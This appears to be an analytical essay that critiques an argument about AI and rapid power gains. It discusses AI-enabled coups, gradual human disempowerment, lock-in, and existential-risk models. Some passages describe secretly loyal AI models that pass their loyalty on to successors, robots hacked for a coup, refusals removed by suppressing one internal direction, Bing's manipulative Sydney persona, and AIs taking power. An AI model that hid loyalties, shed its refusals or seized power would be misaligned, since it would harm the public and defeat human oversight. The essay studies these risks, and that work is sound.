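| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 20 | 2.7% | over 99% |
| 50 | 11% | nearly 100% |

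A lead of 50 percentage points is extreme by past standards. If the rest of the economy grew at 2%, the machine-run sector would have to double about every 16 months, which is within Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy.

The starting share matters much less than the difference in growth rates. A sector that began at 0.1% would take only 50% longer to reach the crossing point. Most of the visible change comes late, since the sector still produces only about 9% of output halfway to the crossing point. A government that waited for the sector to become a large part of the economy would have used up much of its time to respond.

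However, a share of output is only a rough measure of power. The calculation leaves out prices, which tend to fall fastest where output grows fastest. Jones and Tonetti showed that computers improved enormously while their share of business income fell. A machine-run sector could likewise produce a vast quantity of cheap goods and still earn a small share of the economy's income.

A sector's importance can also differ from its size. Farms produce about 1% of American output, but people would starve without farming. Central banks employ few people but affect almost everyone. Machines could produce half of everything but still make only what their customers ordered. We would have to know who could change those orders to know who had the power.

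### Humanity, a few people, or the systems

Flint claims that people will gain power for a time, but he does not say which people. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly becomes powerful and writes that "we are collectively the teenager", as though everyone would receive the power together. But if AI made five people immensely powerful and everyone else slightly weaker, it would still be true that humans had gained power.

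Because Flint defines power by the effects of small design changes, it makes sense to say that whoever can choose and make those changes holds a system's power. If voters can choose and make them through their governments, the public holds it. If only a company's directors can, they hold it. If the system determines its own design and nobody can overrule it, the system holds it. Power can also have no holder, as with the myxoma virus once it had escaped.

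Humanity as a whole would hold the growing power only if institutions let people in general direct the systems, not just buy the results. Grace expects owners to sell most of AI's work to society at large and keep the proceeds. Customers would then get better medicine and cheaper goods, and some would gain more control over their own lives. But they would have no more say in what the systems did next unless elections, courts and regulators gave them more.

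A few people could hold this power only if they could keep others from getting it. A company's lead matters little if competitors can match its model within months or if anyone can download something nearly as good. The owners would also need governments to be unable or unwilling to tax, regulate or seize what they had built. Keeping a model for the company's own use would make it easier for a few people to hold power. So would machinery that no longer needs a large staff's cooperation, which could matter in a coup.

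The systems themselves would hold power only if they pursued outcomes that people had not chosen and people could not correct them. In Ngo's argument, this happens because AIs have goals of their own. In Critch's production web, it happens through competition, even if no single AI seeks power. Greater ability alone would not be enough. Grace notes that AIs might have no wages, property or votes, and that people might distrust them. Ability doesn't reliably bring power among humans either, since people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

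Grace's comparison with corporations is a harder objection. Corporations are far more capable than any individual, pursue goals that differ from most people's, and seek power, yet people have broadly kept them under control. An argument that AI systems will take power has to explain why it doesn't apply to corporations too. One explanation that Grace considers is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Flint's systems would have no human components, so his idea supports the argument that AIs will take power, although he was trying not to rely on it.

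The power could also pass from one holder to another, and how bad that is depends on who held it before. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of society from people losing democratic control. If a few owners had already taken power from everyone else, AIs that then took it from the owners would barely change how much say most people had.

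## What is lost when people are no longer inside

Whoever controls a system today has to act through other people. A president needs soldiers and clerks, and a company's owners need its staff. These people sometimes refuse orders. Their employers have to keep them willing to work, and every few decades younger people replace them. None of this counts as output, so engineers who automated a system one job at a time could remove it without noticing.

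### Why rulers need obedience

Flint gives refusal little weight in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, writing that the people inside a system generally cannot influence it or shut it down. This is true of most individuals. For example, a clerk who won't stamp a form is warned and then replaced.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp reached a different conclusion by considering all the clerks together. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers have no power of their own. They depend on other people's labour, skills and property, and on a general belief in their right to rule. Even punishment depends on obedience, because somebody has to make the arrests and guard the prisons. If enough people stop cooperating for long enough, the ruler loses power.

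A few people can stop an order by refusing it if it has to pass through them. If any of ten officers can stop an order, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the order has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of getting through. But real officers watch one another. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight other soldiers. One refusal can therefore lead to many more, but fear can also keep anyone from refusing first.

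### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally commanded nearly all the country's armed forces.

Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect him. The plotters planned to storm the building early on 21 August. Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, would break in while paratroopers and Interior Ministry troops dealt with the crowd. Alpha's officers expected the assault to kill many people and refused to take part. Commanders of the other forces held back too. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured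 vehicles nearby, but the assault never came. The defence minister then ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

Much of this account comes from officers who later had good reason to say they had refused on principle. Some were probably waiting to see who would win. The plotters had also made mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin on the first morning. But whatever the officers' motives, people inside the system stopped the coup by not acting. Flint's general statement leaves this out.

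Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and his army went in under other commanders.

### Coups without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if machines replaced soldiers and officials. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking, and describes three ways a small group could use such AI to seize a country.

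A leader could openly demand loyal machines. In one scenario, an army facing a powerful rival hurriedly replaces its soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never specify which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

The head of an AI company whose researchers were all AIs could also tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually into the systems the army bought. Davidson and his co-authors thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed in 2025, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object.

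Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack the army's robots or design new weapons. They would not need to take over the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Once in power, the new rulers would have less to fear from strikes, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The rulers could even use it to replace the allies who had helped them. Sharp's theory would still be true, but most people could no longer protect themselves by refusing to cooperate. The peace researcher Ralph Summy argued in 1994 that the success of nonviolent resistance depends less on how ruthless a ruler is than on whether the ruler needs the people resisting.

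People who refuse an order also warn others, even if the order is still carried out. One of Forethought's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped cause a public outcry. A machine that silently carried out the order would not have given Congress and the public that warning.

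The robots of late 2026 swap cables under supervision and are a long way from replacing soldiers. But a government could automate much of its surveillance, censorship and administration first, because that work doesn't need robots.

### Obedient people and disobedient machines

People have often failed to refuse immoral orders. In July 1942, German commanders sent Reserve Police Battalion 101 to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The historian Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) how their major offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Others dropped out later, but the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. Officials have also refused orders they should have followed. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, many officials in the American South obstructed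 desegregation for years.

An AI that reliably refused to commit atrocities would be an improvement on such people. Anthropic aims for something like this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic points out that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. Claude could be a stronger check than people in one respect, because if one copy of a model refuses, the other copies probably will too, whereas a general who meets a reluctant officer can look for a more willing one.

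The same uniformity is dangerous if the model obeys. Suppose the ten officers were copies of one AI that all reacted the same way, with a 10% chance of refusing. The order would get through 90% of the time instead of 35%. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. For instance, human officers could each control a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people.

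Judgment is another difficulty. Alpha's officers could see the crowd for themselves, while an AI might have only the reports its commander chose to give it. The AI would also have to decide what was legal when a president and a court disagreed. Training it to defer to a committee would give that committee the power to stage a coup.

Whoever controls a model can retrain it. Anthropic's constitution says Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but should not use lies or sabotage to resist legitimate correction or retraining, because its own values might be mistaken. As a result, Claude's refusals protect the public only while the people in charge of its training want them to. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

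A model's refusals can be easy to remove, by a method no general can use on an army. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 chat models that anyone could download and found, in each one, a single pattern of internal activity that largely determined whether it refused a request. When this pattern was suppressed, the models complied with harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities.

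### What people gain from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence institutions not only deliberately, as when officers refuse an order, but also without trying to, because the institutions need them. The paper calls an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People can keep institutions aligned *explicitly*, by voting or going on strike. It also happens *implicitly*, because an institution that depends on people has to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the implicit part because we have never lived without it.

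In the economy, people are both the workers and the customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers' pay has made up around 60% of it for over a century. A town has coffee shops because its residents earn wages and some of them like coffee. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms would have reason to switch to AI because they can copy it cheaply and don't owe it a minimum wage. People who expected this would also spend less on their own training, which would leave them even less able to compete.

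States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. A country that wanted productive workers and a motivated army had reason to offer schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, and must avoid angering them or their families too much. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Better surveillance could also let it stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and advise on which ones to pass.

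Culture depends on people to pass it on. Recipes and crafts spread partly because they help those who learn them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear as their communities lost out to others. This limited the harm, which was still often terrible. If AIs wrote, shared and read most of what circulated, an idea could spread without benefiting any human.

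Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the stories became part of the text on which companies trained later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little damage, but it seems to have survived partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

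One of these institutions may not be able to correct the others. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend for their money on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say this moves the problem from the economy to the state.

Disempowerment can vary in severity, and it can happen without an AI disobeying anyone. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

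### Could people keep control without working?

The most obvious objection is that people would own the machines. The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised this in August 2025 with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. Wiblin said that if the profits of AI all go to human owners, people should end up richer and more powerful than before.

Duvenaud answered that owners can miss out on new wealth. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy had the land and the political connections, yet most of the new money went to others. English monarchs once had enormous power and are now figureheads. Duvenaud feared that human owners would become the useless heads of a machine economy they didn't understand. At first they might live in luxury. Later, when land or energy ran short, others might think it selfish for one family to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds.

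The comparison with aristocrats is weaker than it looks. Aristocrats mostly owned farmland, while the new wealth came from other people's factories, but the owners of AI companies would own the source of the new wealth. Aristocrats also lost power to manufacturers and workers, who could withhold what the country needed. AIs would gain the same leverage only if they could and would withhold their work. If they always obeyed, the country's need for them would give power to whoever commanded them. Duvenaud conceded to Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share.

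Most people own little, so for them votes matter more. Pensioners show that a group can do well without working. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners once worked, and today's workers want the system to continue because they expect to retire. A population that never worked would have only its votes and whatever sympathy it could win.

States funded by oil are probably the closest existing parallel. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with oil money need less from taxpayers and can use it to buy the army's loyalty. Political scientists disagree about how much this harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for natural resources to produce dictatorship. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980 oil has helped dictators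 stay in power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive when a government needs less tax, although Norway still needs its people as soldiers, officials and oil workers.

Duvenaud expects competition to put even good institutions under pressure. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, they could spend their time protesting, and he thinks governments would restrict their freedom to avoid collapse. Wiblin noticed a tension here, since people who could bring down a state still have some power. Duvenaud replied that this power would provoke the crackdown.

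### A society that reacts

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that gradual accounts assume technical progress will continue without interruption, while society slides towards disaster and nobody effectively resists. The feedback in these accounts only makes things worse, whereas in the history of technology people have also slowed inventions down, redirected them and fought over them.

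Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over most work could lead to mass movements or serious conflict before AI does so. He calls this a "social singularity". AI development might then proceed at different speeds in different countries, or reverse in some.

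This is a good reason to doubt that events will unfold smoothly. The objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. But they give little evidence about how strong either side would be. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject. They were reacting mainly to electricity bills, water use and pollution, long before AI had made people unnecessary. But conflict would not always help people keep control, because a war would give armies a strong reason to automate faster.

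### How death changes institutions

Institutions also change because the people in them die. Between November 1982 and March 1985, three elderly Soviet leaders died in office. Gorbachev, who was 54, succeeded them and began the reforms that the plotters of 1991 wanted to stop. If the first of the three had lived in good health for another century, those reforms might never have begun.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist died, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in the field, often drawing on different ideas.

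Hobbes's artificial man needed rules of succession for this reason, but such rules preserve offices better than aims. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of its predecessors' commitment to the founders' aims. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, less than 2% would remain. The Catholic Church, which is far older than that and has unusually strong rules about doctrine, has still changed its positions on lending at interest and religious freedom.

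If software replaced the people, an institution might escape this kind of change. The result could be *lock-in*, where some values or institutions persist for a very long time and people can hardly change them. The writer Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he admitted that this part of his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and was supported by some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a detailed technical report.

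### Keeping the same aims for a million years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Jess Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of aims and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The first step is to store the aims without losing anything. Every storage device makes errors, but a computer can keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a small chance p of going wrong in a year, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority of n copies will be wrong is roughly

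C(n, k) × p^k, where k = (n + 1)/2

Here n is odd and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. In the table, p is one in a thousand, which would be very poor storage. The table shows how many errors to expect over a million years in a file of a billion bits, enough for about a hundred long books.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong bit each year | Errors in a million years |
|---|---|---|
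| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 billion |
| 9 | about 1 in 8 trillion | 126 |
| 15 | about 6 in 10²¹ | 0.000006 |

Fifteen copies of the file would almost certainly preserve it without error, whereas a single copy soon turns into noise. The calculation fails if one event can damage most of the copies at once, so the institution would have to store them far apart, on different kinds of equipment.

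Even a perfect text is not enough, because somebody has to interpret it. The American constitution doesn't mention wiretaps, and judges have argued about what its framers would have wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing minds as well as words. If an institution's founders were AIs or emulated people, it could restart a saved copy of them whenever a new question came up. The copy would begin from the same state each time, so centuries of experience would not change its opinions.

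The AIs doing the daily work might still drift as they learned. The institution could test them, have them check one another and regularly restore them to an earlier version. In an extreme case, it could forbid any reasoning that might lead them to change their aims, which would end much of philosophy.

Such an institution would still need protection from outside forces. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make their strongest claim only for one backed by most of the world's economic and military power. A smaller one could lose a war to a rival. Even a world government could fall to a natural catastrophe or an alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. An institution could also fail from the start if its AIs did not have the aims its founders intended. The founders could even include a way to change those aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in would be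 feasible, not that anyone will choose it.

The philosopher William MacAskill considered a wider range of lasting effects in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on which route history took. MacAskill argues that events this century could affect the very distant future even if nobody ever sets up a perfectly stable institution. For example, people might live indefinitely, or alter their own minds so that their preferences stayed fixed. The first groups to settle other star systems might be able to defend them against any latecomer. These effects would make some futures more likely without ruling out the rest. They are harder to assess than error correction because they depend on what people will want and on military technology that doesn't exist yet.

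### Improvement and permanence

Flint's premise 6 seems to count against lock-in. If people can improve a system at every level, they can also change its aims at every level. A new government that wants different verdicts from a human court has to wait for judges to retire, or find a way to remove them. It could change an automated court with a software update. Taking people out of an institution therefore makes its aims easier both to preserve and to replace, and which happens depends on who is allowed to make changes.

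To last, an institution would have to close some of its levels to improvement. Engineers could lock an AI's aims and go on improving everything else if the aims were stored in a separate file, but trained neural networks don't store them that way. Any upgrade could alter the system's aims by accident, as with the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. The old version could test the new one before handing over, but it would catch only the changes its tests were designed to detect.

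How much of this risk an institution has to accept depends on its rivals. Its aims may drift if it keeps improving, but if it stops while its rivals continue, it may soon be too weak to defend those aims. An institution with no serious rivals could stop without that danger, so lock-in is more likely after a contest for power has ended than during it.

Until then, the people who control the systems can still correct them. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it had kept the earlier version and still controlled the computers that ran the model.

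## Whether a rapid gain in power is dangerous in itself

Systems that people can still correct could do great harm if the people in charge use them badly. Step 7 of Flint's argument is about this danger, and *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* supports it with a historical trend and a comparison. Neither depends on an AI escaping human control.

The comparison between a suddenly powerful teenager and the rise in both human power and existential risk over ten thousand years is inexact. The danger with the teenager depends on the gap between power and wisdom, whereas the historical trend measures power but not wisdom.

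Unlike a teenager, humanity also has billions of minds and no adults to consult. Many of its worst failures are failures to cooperate, and sensible people can still end up in a war none of them wanted. Flint relied on this point when a reader challenged him.

### The exchange under the post

The reader could think of only two gains in power, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, that might have raised the risk of extinction or something equally bad. The reader doubted that nuclear weapons could end humanity, which left only biological weapons. How quickly people had developed these weapons also seemed irrelevant to the danger. The reader thought most inventions make humanity safer by giving it more ways to cope with disasters such as a meteor impact.

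Flint answered that existential risk comes from dangerous technology combined with poor coordination. He added that a poorly coordinated humanity raises the risk even when it develops only the precursors of bioweapons. The reader called this circular, arguing that Michael Faraday's discoveries in the nineteenth century may have been a distant step towards dangerous AI, but only people who already think AI is dangerous would count them as evidence. Flint replied that no existential catastrophe has ever happened, since otherwise nobody would be here to discuss it, yet people still think bioweapons could cause one.

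Flint is right that a risk can be real without having led to disaster, just as someone who survives Russian roulette was still in danger. It also matters little that nobody before 1945 worried about such risks. The historian Thomas Moynihan argues that the idea of a human-caused existential catastrophe hardly existed 300 years ago, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) note in *Existential Risk and Growth*. The charge of circularity doesn't defeat the post's own claim, because the post leaves AI out. Nuclear weapons exist now and didn't in Faraday's time, whatever one thinks about AI.

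But counting precursors doesn't help Flint much, because the precursors of protection should count too. Faraday's work, for example, also led to the refrigerators that keep vaccines cold. The reader is also right that there are very few cases. Human-caused existential risk probably stayed almost constant for thousands of years and then jumped in the twentieth century, which is weak evidence for a general rule about gains in power.

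### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the size of that jump in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The table gives his main estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. These estimates come from *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with Ord, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

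| Danger | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The estimate of natural risk has the best support. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of destroying it in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Any species that can do this calculation must have survived, even if only by luck, so other evidence helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a study that also used the survival of other mammals and the record of past natural catastrophes. It put the natural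 risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century.

No such record exists for human-caused risks. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and would have had a 45% chance of surviving that long even at a risk of 1% a year.

If we leave out AI, as Flint does, Ord's human-caused risks come to about 9%, or 900 times the natural risk, but nearly all of this comes from engineered pandemics and from dangers that are speculative or unknown. These estimates are forecasts about the coming century, so they aren't evidence of what past gains in power did. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are a fairer test, and together they come to about 0.3%, still 30 times the natural risk.

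Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the 0.3% would have to be 30 times too high for the true risk to be at the natural level. A reader who doubts that nuclear war could end humanity might think the estimate is that far off, but for anyone else, Flint's claim that the risk has risen looks fairly safe.

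On these estimates, the risk could also rise even if most inventions make people safer, because natural risk was so low that removing all of it would lower the total by only one chance in 10,000, a tenth of what Ord thinks nuclear war adds. Astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across that come near the Earth, and probably all the larger ones, but the danger from asteroids was already very small.

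Ord's explanation of the rise resembles the teenager comparison. He follows the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom. In 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees. Ord thought the total risk would be about one in three if people went on mostly ignoring these dangers, but he halved that estimate because he expected people to respond.

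In a later update, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. This increase did not require more powerful weapons, which supports Flint's view that coordination matters as well as technology.

### How faster growth could lower the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach almost the opposite conclusion to Flint's. They argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if each new technology is dangerous.

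Suppose that the chance of catastrophe in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Then

total danger = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (danger per year at that level × years spent there)

and the chance of survival is e^(−total danger). If humanity faces a 0.1% risk every year for 300 years before it reaches safety, the total is 0.3 and the chance of survival is 74%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 150 years and the chance rises to 86%. If progress stops halfway, the danger never ends, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

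This assumes that safety lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to hope so, which is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In their main model, the danger per year is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where A is the most that society could consume and x is the share that it does consume. It gives up the rest to reduce risk, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous process. In their example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the danger doubles. If they instead keep their consumption where it was, x falls to a half and the danger also falls by half (2 × ½² = ½).

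Poor societies in the model spend nothing on safety because they value extra consumption too highly, so the danger rises at first. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have a more valuable future to protect, so they spend more on safety and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution.

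They illustrate it with a risk that is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip a decade of danger.

### What that result assumes

Flint's argument depends most on the assumption that everything speeds up together, including protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen if protection moves at its own pace. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while laws and safety tools reduce the danger by a factor of (1 + t)². The danger at any time is then (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is 0.5, the total over all future time is 2, so survival is possible. If k is 1.5, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

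The benefits of wealth also depend on good policy. In the model, a single planner balances consumption against safety for all of civilisation. This planner may care little about the distant future but has no rivals. A commenter on an earlier draft, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that risk may not fall if people fail to coordinate. For AI, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology.

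Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal. Flint's worry about coordination therefore applies to the assumption about policy that the model needs.

Two more assumptions are that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, and that a growing society can reduce the danger without becoming poorer. If either fails in the main model, a catastrophe is certain in the long run.

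Finally, the danger may come from making new discoveries, not only from living with old ones. Doing experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk if each one carries the same risk whenever it happens, but faster progress can raise the total if experiments are more dangerous when several run at once than in sequence. In the model, good policy can offset this, partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at no extra cost. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

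Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), a revised version with the same title, concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite, so growth could also be too fast. The model is a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever, but a much weaker one for speeding up one technology, such as AI, while everything else continues at its usual pace.

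### Speed and size

Flint says that *quick* increases in power have raised existential risk, but his evidence is mostly about how large the increase was. Comparing today with ten thousand years ago can't show whether the same gain would have been safer if people had made it more slowly. To show that, he would need examples of similar gains made at different speeds, and he gives none.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes *state hazard*, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from *step hazard*, which comes from each advance, however long the advance takes. Gan applies the distinction to losing control of AI, but it also fits nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear war is a state hazard. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans, which would have been a step hazard. Waiting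 a year would not have made the test safer unless they had used the time to check their calculations.

By itself, going slowly leaves step hazard unchanged and adds to state hazard, so it helps only if people use the time to build protection. The invented figures below illustrate this. The gain in power has a total step hazard of 0.10, spread evenly over the period, and a state hazard of 0.005 a year until the gain is complete, after which the world is assumed to be safe.

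| | Chance of catastrophe if the gain takes 10 years | If the same gain takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Protection never improves | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| Protection halves both hazards every five years | 7.8% | 6.5% |

The slower path is more dangerous in the top row but safer in the bottom row. Gan finds a much larger benefit in a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% if an AI company starts with a period of pure safety research, then develops AI at the usual pace while continuing that research. This reduction requires safety research to be productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection such research provides.

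The history of nuclear weapons suggests that protection can lag well behind power. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, fourteen years after both had the bomb, because they had found it dangerously hard to communicate during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A slower arms race would have given them more time to do this, but they might still have waited for a crisis. Ord expects near misses to prompt action on AI and engineered pandemics too. If people learn mainly from near misses, a slower gain in power makes them safer only if a near miss comes early enough for them to act on it before a disaster they can't survive.
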